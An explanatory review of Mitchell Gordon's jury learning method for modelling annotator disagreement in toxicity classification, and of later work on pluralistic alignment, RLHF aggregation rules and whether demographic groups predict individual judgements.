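# Mitchell Gordon's jury learning and pluralistic alignment: influence and criticism

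## What Gordon proposed: choosing whose judgement a model learns

Jury learning is a method for building machine-learning classifiers for questions on which people disagree, such as whether an online comment is toxic. Its lead author, the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon, earned his doctorate at Stanford University, did a postdoc at the University of Washington and then became an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the MIT School of Engineering. He also works at OpenAI. The abstract of his dissertation, *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement* (2023), opens with the question behind the method: when people disagree, whose labels should a model learn to imitate?

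### Majority vote and what it throws away

To train a toxicity classifier, a developer recruits annotators, often through a crowdsourcing site such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asks several of them to label each comment. Suppose three of five annotators answer "not toxic" and two answer "toxic". The developer usually records only the majority label, "not toxic", and treats it as the ground truth for training and grading the model. The resulting data don't show that two annotators disagreed, or who they were. If the same kinds of people are outvoted on comment after comment, the model learns almost nothing of their view.

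Keeping all five labels in the training data does not solve this by itself. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jury Learning* that a model giving one answer per comment makes the fewest errors by matching the largest group's label. Gordon calls the result an "aggregate pseudo-human". Majority voting is still common, and *When annotators disagree*, a research paper from Amazon, lists it among the methods that industry often uses to combine annotators' labels.

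The loss matters little for many tasks, since few people dispute whether a photograph shows a cat, but it matters for toxicity. Gordon told VentureBeat that the idea came to him and Michael Bernstein, one of his doctoral supervisors at Stanford, while they were trying to train a toxicity classifier on a popular dataset. They simulated collecting the dataset again with other randomly chosen annotators, and about 40% of the majority labels flipped. Gordon compared this to polling five people on a contested topic, where the majority depends on which five the pollster reaches. In *Human-AI Alignment*, a later tutorial by Shen, Gordon and colleagues (2025), he concluded that every dataset already has an implicit jury, though the developer has never looked at who is on it.

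### How much disagreement a high score hides

A year before jury learning, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* how a classifier's score changes when annotators who disagree with the majority are counted. Their main example was a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, with four to ten annotators per comment. The best published model on it had a ROC AUC of 0.95. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect ranking earns 1. (VentureBeat misreported it as the percentage of comments the classifier gets right.) When Gordon and his colleagues compared predictions with the opinions of individual annotators instead of the majority label, the attainable score dropped to 0.73.

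Some disagreement is only carelessness, and the authors took trouble to remove it. Their target was each annotator's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question again and again. The Jigsaw data contain about 100,000 annotations in which someone met the same comment more than once. If a person departs from their primary label with probability *p*, two of their answers to a yes-or-no question will differ with probability *r* = 2*p* − 2*p*², which gives

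*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2.

In one band of contested comments, 29.1% of repeated answers differed, so *p* came to 0.176. Gordon and his colleagues subtracted the expected slips from the observed split of opinion, which increases the majority's share, and then scored the classifier against labels drawn from the corrected split. They checked the correction on 2,662 cases in which an annotator had judged the same comment at least three times. It moved ROC AUC only 35.5% of the way towards the value computed from people's most frequent answers, so some noise probably remains in the 0.73.

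The drop mostly reflects disagreement among annotators rather than the weakness of one classifier. Gordon and colleagues also scored an imaginary "oracle" that always returns the majority answer, which makes it perfect by the ordinary standard. It reached only 0.734, and a real model that they trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726, close to that ceiling. The oracle's recall was 0.494, meaning that about half of the individual judgements of "toxic" were on comments that the majority had judged non-toxic. The same adjustment lowered scores far less on tasks with little dispute. The oracle kept an accuracy of 99.7% at telling apart the senses of an ambiguous word, compared with 62.6% at judging the credibility of news articles.

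As long as a classifier gives one answer per comment, somebody will disagree with it, so better engineering cannot close this gap. Its developers still have to choose whose judgement it should match.

### Twelve seats, a hundred juries

One response to disagreement among annotators is to have the model predict the split, for example that 60% of them would call a comment toxic. But a platform must still remove the comment or leave it up, and the percentage does not identify the people on either side. Another is to collect new labels from the community that the classifier will serve. That costs money, and the developer has to know in advance whose dissent matters. The method in *Jury Learning* keeps every annotator separate during training and leaves the choice among them until afterwards.

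1. The practitioner fills twelve seats, the default size of an American jury. A seat can specify a characteristic recorded in the dataset, a combination of them (a Black LGBTQ+ woman, say) or one particular annotator. Other jury sizes work too if the dataset holds enough suitable people.
2. The software draws annotators at random to match the seats. These are the jurors.
3. A model predicts the rating that each juror would give the comment, from 0 for not toxic to 4 for extremely toxic.
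4. The software averages the predicted ratings into that jury's verdict. For a yes-or-no task it takes a majority vote of the jurors instead.
5. It draws new juries to the same specification, 100 in the authors' tests, and returns the median of their verdicts.

So majority rule survives inside the jury. What the practitioner changes is the electorate.

The tutorial slides give an example with four jurors. The model predicts that they would rate a comment 0.84, 0.91, 1.34 and 0.89, which averages about 0.99. Two more juries of the same composition average 1.14 and 0.93, so the median verdict is 0.99. In the 2022 experiments, Gordon and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if it scored 1 or higher. This comment falls just below that threshold, although the second jury alone would have put it above. Drawing many juries makes the decision depend less on which jurors happen to be selected. The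 software can also report what share of the juries went each way, which indicates how uncertain the decision is. Using the median also limits the effect of a few badly wrong predictions, though Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it helps less when the model errs in the same direction for most jurors.

The jury's composition can vary with the content being judged. In one example, six jurors are permanent and the other six seats go to women when a tweet contains the hashtag #metoo, or to Black jurors when it contains #blm. The software can also search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

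### Predicting a person's rating

All of this depends on step three, where the software estimates how someone would rate a comment they have never seen. Gordon and colleagues noticed that film services face a similar task. A recommender system predicts a viewer's rating from that viewer's past ratings and those of people with similar tastes. Some viewers have usually rated the film already, but a new comment has no ratings, so the software has to start from the comment's words.

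The authors therefore joined two existing systems and trained them together. One was BERTweet, a language model that had learned from English-language tweets. The other was a recommender design known as a Deep & Cross Network. The combined model works with three sets of numbers:

- a representation of the comment's text, which places similar comments near each other;
- a representation of the groups to which the annotator belongs, such as gender, race or political affiliation, which pools the evidence from all members;
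- a representation of the individual annotator, which captures how that person departs from their groups.

The network learns how the three interact and predicts a single rating. Pooling by group helps because most annotators judge too few comments for the network to learn each person's outlook from scratch. The individual part matters because members of a group disagree with each other, and Gordon and his colleagues found that predictions for individuals became clearly worse without it.

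Training needed only one graphics card. Gordon and his colleagues first adapted BERTweet to toxicity with the Jigsaw data, then trained the whole model for two passes over their main dataset. After that, they froze the language model, because it tends to overfit quickly, and trained the remaining parts for eight more passes.

### The data and the jury-level test

The main dataset came from Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They gathered 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan and obtained five ratings for each from a pool of 17,280 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. They chose five as a compromise between cost and coverage. In a pilot with ten raters per comment, the average after five ratings was close to the ten-rater average for 78% of comments. Each worker rated at least 20 comments and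 answered questions about themselves, and those answers allow a practitioner to fill a jury seat by group.

All five raters gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. That figure shouldn't be applied to ordinary online conversation, because Kumar and colleagues deliberately sought comments that people would disagree about. They scored candidate comments with Perspective, Jigsaw's automatic toxicity scorer, and took half of the final set from the middle range of scores, where pilot raters had agreed least. This makes the dataset better for testing jury learning, since easy cases would leave a jury little to decide, but it also means that the results describe hard cases.

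To test whole juries, Gordon and colleagues needed comments that many people had rated. None had twelve ratings, but some had ten, so they treated those ten annotators as the jury. Across 550 such juries, they compared the average of the ten actual ratings with the average of the ten predicted ones. The mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the two on the scale from 0 to 4, was 0.27. A standard classifier, built on BERTweet but without information about annotators, had an error of 0.41.

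Gordon and his colleagues call it surprising that jury learning outperforms the standard classifier even when the jurors are simply the people who happened to label the comment, but their own explanation shows that part of the gain is to be expected. With only ten raters, the average depends heavily on who they are. Jury learning receives their identities as an input, whereas the standard classifier must give the same answer for any ten raters. The advantage should shrink as the panel grows and individual leanings cancel out, so the result is weak evidence that jury learning is better at estimating what a whole population thinks. It does support the narrower claim on which the method rests, that a model can predict the collective verdict of a particular set of people on a comment new to it. Because the ten jurors were fixed, however, the test did not check the part of the procedure that repeatedly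 draws juries from a practitioner's specification.

### Where the jury metaphor stops

The jurors in jury learning are predictions based on ratings that people once gave alone. Unlike real jurors, they do not hear evidence, argue or change their minds, and the annotators take no part in the later verdicts issued in their name. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They borrow from the courtroom the use of a group of voters instead of a single decision-maker, and some process for selecting them, but expressly leave out deliberation. Selection also differs, because the parties in an American court contest who may sit, while the practitioner in jury learning can simply choose. The word "jury" therefore suggests a reasoned judgement that the method does not supply, and "panel" would have been a more modest name.

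*Jury Learning* (2022) demonstrates the method only on toxicity. Gordon and his co-authors expected it to carry over to any task with real disagreement, a suitable underlying model and records of who the annotators are, and they suggested medical decisions and poster design as candidates. The paper includes no experiments on these other tasks.

The error figures also date from that year. They compare two systems built on a small language model for tweets, so they don't show how well a current model would predict the same people. The question of whose judgement a model should learn is still relevant. Gordon helped extend it to language models in Sorensen, Moore and colleagues' *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank chatbot answers and to rate and write criteria for a good one,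 to find out which values lie behind their disagreements. The objections also remain relevant. The four most important concern who selects the jury, whether demographic groups can stand in for values, what the annotation costs, and whether the method gives standing to harmful views.

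## How later work took up the ideas: from annotator models to RLHF

Some researchers tested their own methods against jury learning or extended it, others cite it as an earlier attempt at the same problem, and a few reached similar ideas without citing Gordon. Any assessment of his influence has to distinguish these cases, particularly since the technique underlying jury learning is older than the 2022 paper.

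### Annotator models before and after jury learning

Predicting each annotator's label separately is known as annotator modelling. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published a working version in *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), the year before jury learning appeared. In their main design, a shared language model, BERT, converts a text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator learns to predict only that person's labels. For a new post, the software predicts every annotator's label and takes a majority vote.

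Davani and colleagues tested annotator models on seven yes-or-no tasks: detecting hate speech in 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, and recognising each of six emotions in Reddit comments. The models matched or beat a classifier trained on majority labels. The spread of their predicted votes also tracked disagreement among annotators better than the usual measures of a classifier's uncertainty. Gordon and colleagues credit earlier annotator-level modelling with improving both performance and uncertainty estimates, so they did not present the technique as their own.

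Gordon and colleagues made annotator models work with far less data per person and let someone choose the voters. Eighteen people labelled the Gab posts that Davani and colleagues used, about 4,800 each on average, which is plenty for training a separate layer per person. The people in the jury learning data rated only about 31 comments each, so Gordon and colleagues pooled the data by group. Davani and colleagues left open how a developer might combine the predicted votes, but in their experiments every annotator counted equally.

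Researchers have since used jury learning as a baseline. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an annotator model that matched or outperformed jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive method, which groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This outperformed both majority voting and models of individual annotators. Much of the predictable disagreement may therefore be between groups of like-minded people, in which case predicting it doesn't require a separate model for each person.

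### A hate-speech study that cites Gordon as a precedent

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) cites both jury learning and Gordon's 2021 work on hidden disagreement. The paper analyses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test data, the annotators split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

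This looks like a difference in where people draw the line. The annotators had also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and 58.2% of pairs who labeled such a post differently had highlighted sets of words that overlapped by more than half. These pairs had apparently noticed the same things and judged them differently.

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three BERT classifiers. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the share of votes for each label, such as two thirds and one third for a two-to-one vote. The third followed Davani and colleagues' design, with an output layer for each of 106 annotators, and averaged their predictions. All three were right on at least 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed, but on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. The annotator model had the widest gap, 28 points compared with 22 for the majority-label model. On disputed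 posts in the "offensive" category, its accuracy fell to 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for the majority-label model. But its errors were less confident: on posts split between hate speech and offensive, its average confidence when wrong was 0.495, compared with the majority-label model's 0.710.

These results are weaker evidence against annotator modelling than they seem. Accuracy on a disputed post is measured against the majority label, so a model that predicts the outvoted annotator's label is scored as wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging the 106 predictions merges the views that the layers had kept separate. They name jury learning as the stronger test but did not run it, partly because HateXplain has no demographic information about its annotators. Their study therefore documents a problem that jury learning addresses, but does not show whether jury learning solves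 it.

### The Roadmap: from labels to chatbot answers

Unlike a toxicity classifier, which outputs a label, a chatbot writes answers. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that score highly. If a single reward model learns from all the raters, it gives each answer one score that doesn't show where they disagreed.

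Sorensen and colleagues, Gordon among them, define three ways in which a language model could respect disagreement instead:

- Under *Overton pluralism*, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question.
- Under *steerable pluralism*, the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies.
- Under *distributional pluralism*, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

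They also found early signs that alignment training makes models worse in the distributional sense. Using an international opinion survey, they measured the distance between a model's spread of answers and that of people in the United States, where 0 means identical spreads. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 afterwards. It also rose for almost all the other models they tested, though these models are now several generations old.

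*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* draws directly on jury learning in its proposals for evaluation. It defines a *jury-pluralistic benchmark*, a test that measures each juror's satisfaction separately and combines the results by a stated rule, and it cites the 2022 jury learning paper for the idea of modelling a jury explicitly. Gordon co-wrote both papers, so this is weaker evidence of influence than adoption by researchers unconnected to him.

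The benchmark needs a score from each juror for each answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a separate reward model for every juror, as in jury learning, and checking the results with real people. The rule that turns the jurors' scores into one is the *welfare function*. They offer a family of such rules, which earlier researchers had used to find statements that a divided group could accept:

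*w* = [(*j*₁^(1−α) + … + *j*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

Here *j*₁ to *j*ₙ are the scores of the *n* jurors, and α sets how much the rule favours the least satisfied jurors. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain average. At α = 1 the exponent is undefined, so the rule uses the geometric mean of the scores instead. As α approaches infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The 2022 method averages the ratings within a jury, which corresponds to α = 0. The benchmark leaves α open, so someone has to choose how much weight to give a badly dissatisfied juror as well as who the jurors are.

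### What one reward model does with many raters

Ordinary RLHF has a welfare function too, although its users seldom choose it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what it is in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The paper cites nothing by Gordon, so its similarity to jury learning appears to come from independent work on a shared problem. Sorensen and colleagues later drew on both jury learning and this paper.

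A standard reward model gives each answer *a* a score *u*(*a*) and assumes that a rater prefers *a* to *b* with probability

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins, totaled over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. (In practice, a small correction stops the scores from growing without limit.) So the answer with more wins overall gets the higher score, regardless of who voted for it. Ranking answers by their average share of wins is equivalent to the *Borda count*, an old voting rule under which each voter awards points by rank. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

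The Borda count registers how many options a rater places below an answer, but not how strongly the rater feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little and harms the poorer ones a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how strong the preference is. An and Du (2026) repeat the Borda result in their review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, and stress that it holds even when designers mean to stay neutral.

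As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* (DPL), in which the reward model learns a range of possible scores for each answer. One version learns an average *μ* and a spread *σ*. It sets the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* at

Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*_b) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If raters choose inconsistently whenever a certain answer appears, the model can fit their choices by widening that answer's spread. More data will not remove the spread, because it represents conflict among the judgements and not the model's ignorance.

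They tested DPL on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without labels to tell them apart. They measured how much of the variation in scores the answers explained. In the version with *μ* and *σ*, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, which showed that DPL had detected the unlabelled conflict between the two objectives.

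The spread of scores can also serve as a warning. On jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time. A second version of DPL, which learns a probability for each of several possible scores, cut this to 13.4% when the researchers judged every answer by the low end of its range of scores. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the low end, since the same model without that step scored the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time.

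The conflict in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, so the results are only indirect evidence about people with different values. Jury learning tracks which raters differ, but the spread, like a predicted split of votes, shows only that they do.

### One disagreement, three winners

A small invented case shows how much depends on the rule. Three jurors score three possible answers from 0 to 1:

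| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Juror 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Juror 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Borda points | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.6** |
| Worst-off juror | 0.1 | **0.5** | 0.4 |

Under the Borda count, each juror gives two points to their favourite answer, one to the next and none to the last. A wins because two of the three jurors put it first. The average selects C, which the third juror likes very much, and the worst-off rule selects B, which nobody likes or hates. In the family of welfare functions above, C wins when α is below 2, B and C tie at 2, and B wins above 2. On these scores, then, ordinary RLHF would favour A, which none of those welfare functions would choose.

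The Borda count has an advantage over the other two rules, which assume that one person's 0.7 means the same as another's. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. The third juror, for example, may just use the top of the scale freely. The Borda count avoids this problem because it needs only the order of the answers, but it would therefore treat the third juror's 1.0 for C exactly like a 0.51. It also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the third juror falsely ranked B first, B would tie with A on four points.

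The right rule for combining annotations also depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three. Annotators may apply the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, supply evidence about a fact or about public opinion, or hold some authority to decide on behalf of the public. For matters of fact, a majority vote is defensible because annotators' errors tend to cancel out. If annotators hold authority, how to combine their votes is a question of fairness, which accuracy figures can't settle. Jury learning fits this last role best, since its jurors count because of who they are. Even there, Coyne notes, majority rule is the default way to settle a dispute, and many people accept its results when they lose.

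### Building the choice into training

Some newer training methods make the rule explicit. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, includes an impossibility result for aligning a model to diverse preferences with a single reward. *MPO* (2025) describes their alternative as using several reward models that capture different preferences and training the chatbot to make the lowest of their scores as high as possible. This applies the worst-off rule to kinds of preference instead of single jurors.

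*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to modelling individuals. It assigns each person an ideal point in an abstract space of answers, and the person tends to prefer the answer nearer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes. For a newcomer, PAL keeps the prototypes and learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons. Chen and colleagues cite the *Roadmap* approvingly on the need for pluralism, but object that its methods let designers decide in advance which dimensions of preference matter. PAL instead learns its prototypes from people's choices. It does not specify how to weigh one person's score against another's, so anyone using it to train a single chatbot for everybody also needs a welfare function.

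In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much such decisions change a finished model. They cite jury learning as a precedent for recovering minority views. They collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned seven language models by direct preference optimisation, a relative of RLHF that needs no separate reward model. An automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results.

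They varied three things:

- **The raters' social group.** Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black raters' judgements raised it by 0.046.
- **The rating scale.** A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, a three-point scale by 0.225 and a yes-or-no scale by 0.198.
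- **The treatment of disagreement.** Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229 and taking the majority by 0.158. When the researchers kept only the answers on which all raters agreed, the reduction was just 0.039.

The gain over majority voting seems to come from preserving how strongly people felt and how far apart they were, rather than from the extra training data left by keeping every rating. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though, like majority voting, it reduces each answer to one label. This explanation agrees with the argument of Siththaranjan and colleagues about what bare comparisons leave out.

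The outcome measure is less suited to the question because it relies on a single judge's opinion of what counts as toxic. That judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time. The experiment shows that respecting disagreement can make a model less toxic by that standard, but not whether the raters in the minority were happier with the answers, which a jury-pluralistic benchmark would report.

### Where the field stood in late 2026

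Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed work available up to 14 October 2026 and organised it by the *Roadmap*'s three kinds of pluralism. Of the 70 papers they collected, 29 stated both a pluralistic aim and a real population to measure it against. Some of these pursue more than one aim or population, which gives 38 entries: 18 distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. The counts cover only the papers their search found. Wu and Bodhwani treat predicting one person's preferences as a neighbouring subject, because success with one user does not show that a system represents a population. The *Roadmap*'s vocabulary has thus become more central than the individual-level modelling Gordon began with.

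*Modular Pluralism* (2024), by Feng and colleagues, put all three definitions into practice. It connects a large chatbot to six small models, each trained on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news or social media. The chatbot can summarise all the models' comments, follow the one that best fits a requested perspective, or answer based on each comment separately and combine the answers, weighted by the population share of the community each model represents. Coverage of the relevant values rose by 68.5% on average.

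Jo (2026) objects in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that nobody has established whether such a model represents its community. Jo instead trained a small Llama model on real survey results. On new questions, the trained model's average distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. However, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

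Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can meet a distributional target for a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an option. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall. Only checking each group separately, or each person as in jury learning, would expose the error.

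## Do demographic groups stand in for values, and what does the alternative cost?

A practitioner who reserves a jury seat for a Black woman usually wants more than a demographic fact: perhaps an ear for racist insults, or experience of receiving them. That hope combines three claims:

- Groups differ on average in how they judge comments.
- Knowing a person's group helps to predict that person's own judgement.
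- A seat reserved for a group therefore brings a particular value to the jury.

Demographic groups differ on average on many tasks, though not all. Inferring one member's view from a group average is the *ecological fallacy*. For example, white annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*).

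A group's average can reveal little about any one member. Suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men would call a comment toxic, in a pool with equal numbers of each. Someone who doesn't know each person's gender does best by always guessing "toxic", and is right 52.5% of the time. Guessing "toxic" for women and "not toxic" for men raises this only to 57.5%. Yet most juries of twelve women would find the comment toxic and most juries of twelve men would not, because combining votes magnifies small differences between groups. Assigning jury seats by group can therefore change verdicts even when group membership is a poor guide to individuals. But two in five women would not call the comment toxic, so it would be a mistake to assume that any given woman on the jury votes as most women do.

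The measured effects of demographics can be small. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues attributed only about 8% of the variation in sexism labels to annotators' demographics. The content of the tweet mattered far more.

### Gordon's figures and a missing comparison

Gordon and colleagues tested how much groups help by removing information from their model. On 5,000 test comments with 24,545 individual ratings, a standard classifier with no data about the raters had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.90. A version of jury learning given the raters' groups but not their identities had an MAE of 0.81, and the full model, given both, had an MAE of 0.61. Groups alone accounted for less than a third of the improvement.

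The full model's errors were also more even across groups. The standard classifier's MAE was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while jury learning's was 0.65 and 0.62.

Gordon and his colleagues themselves cite the ecological fallacy as a reason for modelling individuals. They argue that using one representative voice per group would hide how much its members disagree. Their interface therefore shows where each juror falls within the spread of their group, the juror's past labels, and the model's error rate for that juror. They concede that some risk remains because the method still has to reduce a divided jury to one verdict.

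This is a good answer about how the model predicts ratings but a weaker one about how jurors are chosen. The model predicts a woman's rating partly from her own past ratings, but the practitioner may have put her on the jury only because she is a woman.

The experiment also lacked a model that was given each annotator's ID but not their demographic groups. Orlikowski and colleagues ran that comparison in 2023 on part of the same dataset, with 111,780 ratings from 5,002 annotators. They added a layer for each group, such as everyone aged 25 to 34, to Davani and colleagues' annotator model. As a control, they randomly reassigned annotators to groups, keeping the groups' relative sizes the same.

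Group layers based on real demographic groups did no better than layers based on shuffled groups. The researchers measured performance with macro F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight. For women's ratings, the score was 62.23 without group layers, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. For men's ratings, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. None of the differences was statistically significant, whether the groups were based on gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

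Orlikowski and colleagues say their results are only partly comparable with those of jury learning. Gordon's team measured what individual information adds to group information, while Orlikowski's team measured what group information adds to individual information. Both results can be true, because a person's record may already contain nearly everything the group label would reveal, while the label reveals only a little of what is in the record. The two teams also used different networks and test sets, and Orlikowski's team reduced the ratings to yes or no. They tested one attribute at a time, so they could have missed the effects of combinations, and they left out race and politics.

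### When a profile works like a name

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that included race and combined demographic attributes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 annotators. The five tasks were judging intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of conversations with AI. The model received the text either alone or with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

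Demographics improved the predictions for annotators whose other ratings were in the training data. Annotator ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the IDs made no substantial difference. For annotators who were new to the model, demographics improved the predictions only negligibly.

To explain this, the researchers compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with those who had the most common combinations. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, and the common ones showed no consistent improvement. If the data contain only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, a model can use that description to identify her and learn her habits without learning anything about Asian women in general.

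Jury learning chooses jurors only from people already in the dataset, so it doesn't need to predict anyone else's ratings. But the practitioner usually wants those jurors to represent other people, such as the Black women who use a platform. If what the model learns about some members of a group doesn't carry over to others, their individual records are weak evidence about the rest. A large, well-chosen sample could still estimate the group's average, as an opinion poll does.

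One study of Gordon's dataset appears to contradict this. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict each annotator's rating from a written description of the annotator followed by the comment. Including demographics in the description reduced the mean absolute error from 0.88 to 0.79. Including answers to a short survey about people's online habits, experiences and opinions worked equally well, and including both reduced the error to 0.69. Adding ID numbers made the predictions worse.

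| Information about the rater | MAE, Gordon and colleagues | MAE, Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Groups | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ID | not tested | 0.92 |
| Groups and ID | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Groups and survey answers | not tested | 0.69 |

The ID numbers probably failed for a technical reason, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest. Jury learning trains a separate representation for each annotator, whereas Fleisig's model received the ID as part of the text, where an arbitrary label means little.

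Their data also had no annotator IDs, so they assigned one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so a full set of answers nearly always identified a single person. The researchers divided the data by comment, which meant the same person could appear in both training and testing. Some of the improvement to 0.69 may therefore come from recognising individuals, as in *Beyond Demographics*. Testing the model on new annotators would have shown how much.

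### Newer models that report gains from demographics

Several recent models make more elaborate use of demographics, but the comparisons behind them rarely isolate what the group labels contribute.

DEM-MoE, the annotator model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, comes closest. It passes each comment to two or three specialised subnetworks, chosen based on the text, the individual annotator and the annotator's demographics. On Gordon's toxicity data, it outperformed every model it was compared with for every demographic group, including one that represents individual annotators but not their demographics. But those two models also differ in other ways, so the result can't isolate the effect of demographics as a control with shuffled demographics would. The test also mixed annotators from the training data with new ones, with an overlap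 of 40% for toxicity and 85% to 92% for the other four datasets.

In *Learning Who Disagrees*, Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2026) built a model, DiADEM, that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute. It gave the most weight to race and age. On DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, its predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.75 with actual disagreement. This shows that demographics can help locate the items annotators disagree on, but not that a person's race predicts their rating better than their past ratings do.

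Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, model groups of raters rather than individuals. Their system combines the rater's racial group with the group that the comment targets. On a hate-speech dataset, it achieved an average F1 of 65 across groups, compared with 55 for a model that received the rater's group as text. Training on every member's label, instead of one majority label per group, raised the F1 over all predictions from 61 to 64, so disagreement within groups carried useful information. Neither of the two models the system was compared with used individual IDs. The system can detect that a group is split over a comment, but it cannot identify which members hold which view.

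Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, offer the best explanation for the conflicting results. They randomly split one hate-speech dataset in 1,400 ways and compared models with and without demographics, each time testing on comments and annotators absent from the training data. Demographics tended to help when annotators mostly agreed in the training data but disagreed in the test data. They were also more useful when there was more training data and when the same combinations of attributes had appeared in it.

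In the most favourable of four settings, real demographics raised ROC AUC from 0.647 to 0.660, while shuffled ones lowered it to 0.645. In the least favourable, real demographics made no difference. Demographics can therefore help predict the judgments of people new to the model, contrary to what *Beyond Demographics* might suggest, but the gain is small and depends on the data. Cai and Zafarani recommend using them selectively. Their model adjusts a prediction for demographics mainly when the text leaves the answer uncertain. On Reddit comments rated for offensiveness, this raised ROC AUC from 0.716 to 0.757, compared with 0.739 for a model given the demographics as an input.

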